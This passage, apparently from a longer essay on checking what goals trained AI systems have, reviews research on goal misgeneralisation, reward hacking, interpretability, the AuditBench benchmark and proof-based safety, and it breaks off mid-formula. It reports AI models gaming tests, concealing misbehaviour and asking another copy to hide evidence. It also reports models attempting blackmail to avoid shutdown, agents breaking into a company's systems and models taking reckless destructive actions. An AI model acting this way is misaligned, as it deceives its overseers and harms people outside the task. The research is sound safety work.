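The training method also produces a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps to train the part of the system that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest for positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Both parts were trained on the same reward and neither learned to value the coin, but they learned different wrong goals. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic alone would have mispredicted what the agent did at the wall.

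The later version of the paper also includes a formal test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. The test compares two explanations of a path across a grid, one in which the mover is heading for a particular square and one in which it follows a fixed rule about what is directly in front of it. The test gave a probability above 0.999 that a path to the goal's old position, after the goal had moved, was goal-directed. For a path that wandered at random because it started from an unfamiliar square, the probability was 0.07. These paths came from simple rules the researchers had written, not from trained networks, and the only candidate goals were squares on the grid. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful set of candidate goals is hard in general, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

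### What a proof of perfect training performance would show

Suppose a verifier had proved that the CoinRun agent collects the coin in every level the generator can produce with the coin at the right-hand end. The proof would cover levels that nobody had ever generated, and it would show that no arrangement of monsters and obstacles in those levels could defeat the agent.

Let *E* be this set of levels, *R* a reward of 1 for getting the coin, and *R*′ a reward of 1 for getting to the right-hand end. In every level in *E* the coin is at that end, so an agent earns *R* exactly when it earns *R*′. The statements "the agent always earns *R* on *E*" and "the agent always earns *R*′ on *E*" are therefore equivalent. An agent that seeks the coin and one that only moves right could both satisfy the theorem, so checking the proof, however carefully, would not reveal which goal the agent had learned.

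A theorem about a larger set of levels, with the coin in any reachable place, would separate these two goals. The verifier would fail to prove it for the agent that moves right, and could return a level in which the agent runs past the coin. But, as with the yellow marks, someone has to think of the difference first, and another ambiguity may remain. In a second experiment, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. Nobody could have predicted this from a theorem about mazes that contain only yellow gems. The agent's developers might not have decided whether they wanted it to pursue the colour or the shape.

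The theorems on inferring rewards show that different rewards can fit the same observed behaviour. Here the same ambiguity also affects training, because more than one reward fits the training data. Koch and colleagues suggest that which of these rewards an agent pursues depends on the network's inductive biases, perhaps towards goals that are simpler or that offer more frequent reward. They have no theory that predicts which reward it will be.

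### A case in which the training data distinguished the goals

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that avoids a possible objection to CoinRun, that the agent had no way of knowing the coin was what counted. The agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collects and losing one each time a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none.

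The researchers trained one agent in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it in games of 200. In the longer games it often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields afterwards and missed apples. Agents trained in games of 100 or 200 steps had largely stopped pursuing shields by that point, and collected them about as often as an agent that moved at random.

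The training data did distinguish the goals in this case, because the agent received points for apples and never for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in a short game, so training did not eliminate the preference. The agent collected fewer shields than one that pursued only shields would have, and "prefers shields more than it should" describes it better than either pure goal.

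Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system is capable of doing what its developers intended in the new situation and its behaviour there fits some other goal. They do not require the network to contain a representation of that goal. When they turned another agent's view of its surroundings upside down, the agent got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability.

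"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" also describes a failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. The researchers gave Gopher ten example conversations about evaluating sums, each with exactly two unknown letters. In every example, the computer asked for the values of the letters before giving the answer. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking something before answering. The researchers had not changed Gopher's weights, so ambiguous examples can cause this failure even without further training.

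### Reward hacking and how far it spreads

Developers often train a language model to program by running tests on its code and rewarding the model if the code passes. Sometimes the model can pass without solving the problem, for example by making the program stop before the tests run. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which is specification gaming by a system trained on rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as behaviour that maximises the reward developers can measure while bypassing what they intended.

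*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a very small amount of cheating in the examples a model learned to imitate was enough to make it cheat in later reward training, even if it had otherwise resisted cheating. Some models that could solve the problems honestly stopped doing so because cheating earned high rewards with less effort.

More worryingly, a model trained this way might learn something broader than a few tricks. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They rewarded it for passing tests on 103 programming problems, but had altered the tests so that a correct solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training.

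The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and can gain influence by fabricating a rule violation by a human colleague. In another, it can use blackmail to block the introduction of a system that would detect its misbehaviour. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Researchers call broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

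A small change to the instructions prevented most of this. In some runs, Jose and Stastny used a technique called *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but in the other situations it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Models trained with and without this statement had learned to pass the same tests by cheating, so a proof that they always passed would not distinguish between them. Perhaps the first group had learned to cheat when told that cheating is acceptable, and the second to cheat whenever it helps. These goals are harder to define than "coin" and "right", but the ambiguity is of the same kind.

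Jose and Stastny also tried to provide the reassurance in advance, by further training the model on about 56,000 machine-written documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then expressed approval of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after the reward training, the four runs with the documents misbehaved more than the five without them, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure where higher is worse, compared with between 0.25 and 0.36. The model's statements about cheating were therefore a poor guide to what it would learn from being rewarded for it.

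The documents did work when the researchers used them to create a new association. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more answers based on consequences after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that their training could add an association more easily than override one the model already had, such as a link between cheating and bad character. This explanation is still tentative because they used one model and one set of problems, and another language model judged the behaviour.

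Researchers at Anthropic first reported in 2025 that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, an effect they found strong and consistent in the company's own programming environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce it with open models. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, their models consistently learned to cheat but misbehaved inconsistently elsewhere. They also saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, though one of them agreed that the low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. Reward hacking evidently doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour, and nobody can yet predict when it will.

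*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also links reward hacking with dishonesty, but uses a different method called steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Steering a model towards reward hacking made it less honest, and steering it away made it more honest, though by less. The two traits may share some internal mechanisms, or the pattern may have been imprecise and affected both.

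### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also affects what developers and evaluators can learn from test results. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defined cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

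METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

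The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because they use different specifications of success. One counts a task as solved only if the model solved it within the rules, while the other counts any answer the automatic scorer accepted. Someone who saw only the scorer's results would have greatly overestimated the model's ability, just as someone who saw only the boat's score would have thought it an excellent racer.

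### What the cheating says about objectives

These cases might suggest that language models learn to want high scores, and an incident in July 2026 looks very much like the pursuit of a score. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer.

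Another explanation is that the agents wanted to finish the task and had no honest way left to do so. Those that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task made impossible by an unintended flaw in the benchmark. An agent that has to get an impossible task marked as complete needs to know how the marking works, whatever its ultimate goal. A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* similarly suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. The problems Jose and Stastny used also had no honest solution.

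Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model tasks that it can solve honestly but could solve faster by cheating. A model that cheats only when it cannot find an honest solution should solve them honestly, while one whose only goal is a high score should take the shortcut. The models in *Countdown-Code* took the shortcut, but their training had rewarded doing so, so they may have learned a habit that works in one environment rather than a goal that would guide them in others.

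Some cheating may also occur because the instructions don't make clear that a strategy is forbidden. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Unclear instructions are a less plausible explanation when the model hides what it did. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

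*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that reward hacking results from the situation itself, in which capable models optimise an imperfect measure. If so, cheating during training shows that the measure had a gap but reveals little that is specific to the model. This explanation works less well for cheating in an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol was not trained on METR's scores, so whatever made it cheat in METR's evaluation was already present in the model.

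To trace the source of such behaviour, investigators would need the training history. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not cover the earlier incidents in training. It had the agents' messages and written reasoning, which are good evidence of what they were working towards that week. However, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. In future cases, METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If they did, the developers had rewarded the wrong thing, as with the boat. If the rewards were sound, the case is closer to CoinRun, and correcting the reward would not be enough.

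METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would be more concerned if a later model showed much less cheating. Such a model might have stopped cheating or might have learned to avoid detection, and its test results could look the same either way. METR says that evaluators cannot tell which has happened from the usual pre-release tests, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

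## Attempts to find goals inside trained networks

METR had to infer GPT-5.6 Sol's goals from what the model did and wrote, just as Koch and colleagues had to infer the CoinRun agent's goal from where it ran. Other researchers have looked for goals inside the networks. They have made the most progress with small networks that play simple games, because the possible goals are places on a grid and it is easy to see where the network goes.

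### A network that solves mazes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that members of the CoinRun team had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and in a few mazes it reached neither.

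Researchers took 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, and tried to predict which path the network would take. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. The network's choice therefore depends partly on the layout of the maze.

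One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which affected the network's choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps between them. The network is therefore more likely to head for cheese that is thirty steps away but only two squares away through a wall than the number of steps alone would suggest.

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million weights. About halfway through its calculation, the network produces 128 16-by-16 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers picked out by eye eleven channels whose high values appeared where the cheese was and moved when it moved.

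A channel could track the cheese without influencing what the network does. To test this, the researchers ran the network on one maze while replacing the values in the eleven channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. The move doesn't have to change every time, because two positions of the cheese can require the same move. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move still changed in 11%, so the channels also carry a little information about something else.

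In one experiment, the researchers set a single number in one channel to a high value and left the other 32,767 numbers at that stage of the calculation unchanged. The network then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the further the chosen place was from the route to the top right corner. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, aimed the network at each square of some small mazes in turn, and averaged the probability, per step, of walking straight there. The average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. Because these are probabilities per step, a network at 0.65 would complete a direct ten-step walk only about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese steered the network better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

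Finding a goal here means finding a signal that tracks the target and changes the network's behaviour when someone edits it. This is a good standard, and the cheese channels largely meet it. But cheese is the goal the developers intended, and the circuits that Mini and colleagues identified do not include one for the corner, the goal that makes the network go wrong. There may be no such signal to find, because the corner never moves and a general bias towards moving up and right would take the network there without any internal value that varies from maze to maze. An inspector who found only the cheese channels could have reported, with good experimental support, that the network's goal was to reach the cheese.

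### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have trained networks to play it well using only reward, without giving them a model of the game or a planning procedure. Three papers examine whether such networks plan anyway.

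Two of the attempts use *probes*. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), one probe predicts which way the agent will move at each square of the grid, and another does the same for the boxes. If a probe can make these predictions many moves in advance, the activations contain something like a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares such probes with others that are given only the picture of the level, because a complex enough probe might compute the solution itself.

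As with the cheese channels, the researchers had to show that the network uses the plan. They changed the activations so that the probe would read a different plan, then checked whether the agent followed it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* reports that this worked very well for the agent's own route, in small levels built around a shortcut. However, according to the 2024 paper, most of these levels need no long-term planning. Its researchers used hard levels instead, and needed a more precise way of editing to see any effect. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network has no plan, because the editing method may have been too crude.

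*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further by not using probes. It identifies channels from which a person can read the network's plan directly, then examines the weights to see how the network builds that plan. This is closer to recovering the algorithm, because a probe finds only what it was trained to detect.

Reading a network's plan does not directly reveal its goal. The plan shows where the boxes will go, but the reader has to infer from this and other levels that the network is trying to get them onto the marked squares. If the delivery robot kept such a plan, an engineer could read its route before it left the mailroom. The route would end at a desk with a yellow mark beside it, so it would not show whether the robot was seeking the desk or the mark. In a building with misplaced marks, however, the engineer would see the wrong destination before the robot moved,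 which is better than waiting to see where it goes.

### Goals or dispositions?

Mini and colleagues conclude that their network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. A sceptic could leave out the word "goal" and say that the network has two tendencies, one to drift up and right and one to turn towards cheese that looks close.

The effect of straight-line distance favours the sceptic's view. If an agent placed fixed values on the cheese and the corner, and weighed them against the length of the route, its choice would not depend on how near the cheese was through a wall. The network behaves more like a shopper who buys chocolate because it is beside the till. Nothing in the results suggests that it ranks the two outcomes and picks the better one.

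On the other hand, the network finds its way through mazes that were new to it, whereas a simple reflex to turn towards cheese would fail at the first wall. After the edit, it often finds its way to a place with no cheese. This behaviour fits the definition of a goal in *The syntax and semantics of goals* fairly well, though the network would probably fail the stricter test of Kenton and colleagues, because its weights are frozen. Rajcic and Søgaard would deny that any measurement could show which description is true.

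For the maze network, the sceptic's description seems better. The Sokoban networks are harder to describe without mentioning an outcome, because they represent a box's route in advance and the agent then moves to push the box along it. Networks may differ in degree, and a delivery robot's network may fall somewhere between these two cases.

The choice of description affects what a check has to establish. If a system has one goal, an inspector who identifies it can predict what the system will try to do almost anywhere. If it has a collection of dispositions, the inspector also has to know what triggers each one and which prevails when two conflict, and a new building may combine the triggers in new ways. Mini and colleagues had 5,000 mazes and complete access to a small network, but predictions based on their three distances were still wrong in more than one maze in six.

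### Features and circuits in language models

When a network is trained to solve mazes, researchers can compare a channel's activations with a map of the maze. A language model's possible aims are not locations on a map, and nobody has a list of them, so researchers first need a vocabulary for describing what the model's activations represent.

Single neurons are a poor unit for describing what a network represents. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) recounts that he and his colleagues at Anthropic, the company he leads, found a few neurons in language models with a clear meaning, but most responded to many unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

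Two neurons can represent three concepts. Let the pair of values (1, 0) stand for "cat", (−0.5, 0.87) for "tax" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "rain". Drawn as arrows, the three pairs are separated by equal angles, and if only one concept is present, the pair of values shows which. Yet the first neuron responds to all three, so someone who studied it alone would find no sensible label. The scheme fails when several concepts are present at once. "Cat" and "tax" together give (0.5, 0.87), which is exactly the opposite of "rain", and all three together give (0, 0), the same as when none is present.

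The sparse autoencoders that Ladner and Althoff tested are meant to recover the arrows. They have to rebuild a layer's values from as few features as possible, which in the example means using one feature for each of the three arrows. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One stands for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is about 3% of them at most.

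Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to see what it does. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is the counterpart of editing the cheese channel, and it is good evidence that a feature has something to do with its label. (The active features can change when someone merely rewords a sentence, so a label that fits one wording may not fit the next.)

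In *circuit tracing*, researchers take a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to features in later layers and to the answer. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers used the same method to show that a model chose a rhyme before writing the line of poetry that leads up to it, which is planning in much the same sense as in Sokoban.

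When Amodei wrote this, people had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. Even at one hour each, a million circuits would take one person about 500 years of full-time work, so Anthropic was trying to automate the search. Even with automation, a traced circuit would explain only one answer to one prompt. The rhyme circuit shows that the model was aiming at a certain word in that poem, but no single trace could show that a model aims to be honest, or to keep itself running, across all its conversations.

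### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a newer method for reading activations as lists of words, called the *Jacobian lens*. At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. The Jacobian lens estimates which words the list of numbers at an earlier layer would tend to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text.

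To build the lens for one layer, the researchers make a very small change to the list there and calculate how the final list changes, at that token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts, which gives a table of numbers, *J*. For a list *h* from that layer, the lens computes

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)),

where "norm" rescales the list, *W* is the model's own conversion into words, and softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The averaging is there to separate what the model is generally disposed to say when *h* looks like this from what it happens to say in one context.

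In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern in the activations with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The patterns that the lens picks out account for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations, but they seem to matter much more than the rest for what the model can report. The researchers also split the representation of a concept into the part the lens picks out and the remainder. Swapping the part the lens picks out changed the leading answers as intended in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

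The researchers then applied the lens to a well-known test in which an AI assistant reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", and also "fake" and "fictional". The model often wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the share of runs in which the model explicitly mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

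A behavioural test alone would have given this model a perfect score, so the lens added information. The lens did not reveal a settled aim of avoiding shutdown, because the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of the runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong. The removed words also included "experiment", "scenario" and "hypoth", and removing them all may have affected more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

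Two further experiments used models with deliberately implanted faults. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests and to misbehave more widely. When it received an ordinary request for a function that checks credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. It showed no such words for a comparison model. The researchers describe this as a representation of deceptive intent. But the words had already appeared at an earlier stage of training, when the model had been trained only on documents about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it, so they might be a trace of those documents. On prompts unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of the problem, so an inspector using it would still have needed to choose the right kind of prompt.

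The other model had a hidden objective: to please the automated graders used in training by exploiting their supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the objective. This is closer to a standing goal than anything else the lens turned up. Still, the researchers knew the objective and counted two words they had reason to expect. Someone who saw "reward" and "bias" in a list of 25 words, most of them about being a chatbot, would have a useful lead but could not tell whether the model was exploiting biases or taking care to avoid them, because the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they relate.

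The researchers acknowledge this limit, and also that they cannot make sense of some of the lists. Another limit is more serious for checking goals. With the lens patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and recall facts, though it did badly at tasks that require several steps of silent reasoning. The researchers infer that automatic processing can bypass these patterns, and that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might too. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are private, but Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

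### Interpretability in system cards

Developers now use some of these methods before they release a model, and describe the results in its *system card*, a public report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experiments with features, circuit tracing and *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The features Anthropic examined in Claude Mythos Preview had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work.

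Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Behaviour alone often doesn't settle whether a model has this awareness. A model that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions, and METR thought misunderstanding might explain some of the cheating it saw. If the labels are accurate, the finding is evidence against that explanation for Mythos 5's actions. It does not identify any goal the model has beyond completing the user's task.

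### AuditBench

A system card cannot show how much such an investigation misses, because nobody knows what there was to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building models with known faults and measuring how often an investigator found the faults.

Sheshadri and colleagues took Llama 3.3, the 70-billion-weight model that Jose and Stastny also used, and trained copies of it to show one of 14 behaviours each. Some always flatter the user. Others invent citations about AI safety, write programs that recognise the test cases instead of solving the problem, or subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, each in a different way, for a total of 56. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from documents describing a model that behaves this way.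 All were also trained not to confess.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model working on its own. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each model and each set of tools, so each tool's percentage across all the models is based on 896 investigations.

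| What the investigator had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with a helper model that writes many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes as if it were the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Replies that begin with words chosen in advance, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
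| Replies from the model while a pattern for honesty is added to its activations | 22.3% |

The best tools need no access to the inside of the model. Without the helper, they were useless to the investigator, Haiku 4.5, partly because it seldom used them properly. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask for continuations of raw text, it never did. The table therefore reflects how well Haiku 4.5 works with each tool, and the ranking might differ with a better investigator.

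Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or alter activations. In one group of models trained on documents, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference in the matching group trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points in the remaining half of the models. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above the rate for chat.

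Two cases explain some of these results. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one of these models. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that need no internal access. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the investigator find this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour from these in almost every run.

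The investigator sometimes failed to use the evidence it had. For the model that recognises test cases, the autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but Haiku 4.5 went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Tools could also distract it. When it had Petri's transcripts to read, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and its success with the model that protects animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

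The best result, 58%, is therefore for one small language model, and is weak evidence of what a person could do with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered the objective of the model that pleased its graders. The teams investigated only that model and could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated investigator.

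The measure of success is also generous, because it does not count the nine other guesses, some of which would be false accusations in a real audit. One correct guess also does not show that the model has no second hidden behaviour. Llama 3.3 had oddities before the researchers changed anything, and an investigator who reported one would have scored nothing. The hidden behaviours may be easier to find than a fault that develops over the whole of a model's training, because the researchers added them deliberately through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training leaves clear traces in the activations.

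Most of the 14 behaviours are also not goals, if a goal is an outcome that the model would pursue by different means. A model that becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on has a habit. The model that secretly steers conversations to make users attached to it comes closer to having a goal, and the investigator could usually detect this just by chatting with it, because the behaviour shows in ordinary replies. The benchmark does not include a model whose aim stays hidden until some future opportunity, the case that worries many safety researchers most.

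### Could inspection ever be reliable?

Amodei made the best-known case for inspection in 2025. Investigators can't rely on what a model says or does while they are watching, because deceit is what they are trying to detect. He compared relying on such evidence to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wanted an equivalent of the medical MRI scan that would have a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, and that developers could repeat after each attempt to correct the model. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on success within five to ten years, but he feared that powerful AI would arrive first.

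In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued against a view he had once held. He accepted the criticism of behavioural tests but thought inspection had equally deep faults. He pointed to superposition, to the errors that remain in the best tools, and to the fact that absence is much harder to establish than presence. An inspector who finds no circuit for deception may have overlooked it, and Nanda asked whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule one out. He suggested that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he expected neither inspection nor behavioural tests to reach it for a system far more intelligent than people. He was less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

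One reader replied that 99.9% would be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood. Others doubted that anyone was near that point. One wrote that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of a model they try to explain. Another worried that a reconstruction may carry extra information in the exact values of its features, so that a part seems understood when it isn't. Even 0.1% of a model as large as Llama 3.3 would be 70 million weights, enough for twenty copies of the maze network.

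Another reply was that nobody needs to prove a complete absence of deception. If each generation of models helps to train the next, developers might need to know only whether deception is rising or falling. A tool that misses half the cases could answer this easier question, provided it misses the same share in each generation. If a model learned to avoid the tool, that share would grow, and measured deception would fall while actual deception rose.

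Nanda's critics also cited simple probes that had detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. He answered that he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99% on new models and in unfamiliar situations. Even at 99% accuracy, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. If one conversation in 10,000 involved deception, and a probe correctly classified 99% of both deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, then among a million conversations it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

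The most persuasive point on Amodei's side came from a reader who noted that the models in published experiments have had little training to *appear* harmless, whereas a company's products have had a great deal. Questions and clever prompts may therefore work much better on experimental models than on a product with a hidden aim. The same doubt applies to AuditBench, whose models were trained only briefly not to confess. If so, internal evidence will become more valuable compared with questioning. But Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had caught a model "red-handed" in a realistic setting, and investigators have since come close to doing so by reading what models write. METR's evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour included no inspection of its activations.

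An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. The averages in AuditBench fit that claim, but the blackmail experiment does not, since the researchers exposed the behaviour by removing a pattern from the activations. Nanda does not go as far, and values inspection because its mistakes may differ from those of other checks. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if both miss the same models, 10% still do.

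According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. His team has changed course accordingly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he said that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, to work instead on tasks where it can measure success with today's models. He cited Anthropic work in which adding a simple pattern to a model's activations dealt with its awareness of being tested better than more complicated methods did. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. A probe can only check for an aim that somebody already suspects.

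## Proposals to verify something other than the goal

Some researchers propose to guard against harm from advanced AI without knowing its goals. They would require a proof about each program or action that the system submits.

### Proofs from an untrusted system

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false. Checking a proof doesn't take extraordinary ability, even though finding it may. They mention a checker for Metamath, a formal proof language, that has only 300 lines of code. It examines only the proof, so its result is the same whether the proof's author is helpful or hostile.

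The idea builds on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys some rule, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the sender. Early applications covered modest properties, such as never treating a piece of text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much more ambitious properties.

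For a delivery robot in a hospital, the procedure could work like this:

1. People write a safety rule and a model of how the robot and the people around it can move. They also install a proof checker that the AI cannot change.
2. The AI submits a plan for the next delivery, with a proof that the plan obeys the rule in every situation the model allows.
3. The checker goes through the proof. If any step is invalid or missing, the robot stays where it is.
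4. If the proof is valid, the robot carries out exactly that plan.

Suppose the rule is that the robot must always be able to stop before it touches anyone. A robot that moves at speed *v* and brakes at a rate *a* needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and travels *v*²/(2*a*) in that time. Someone walking towards it at speed *u* covers another *uv*/*a*. The robot must therefore stay at least

*v*²/(2*a*) + *uv*/*a*

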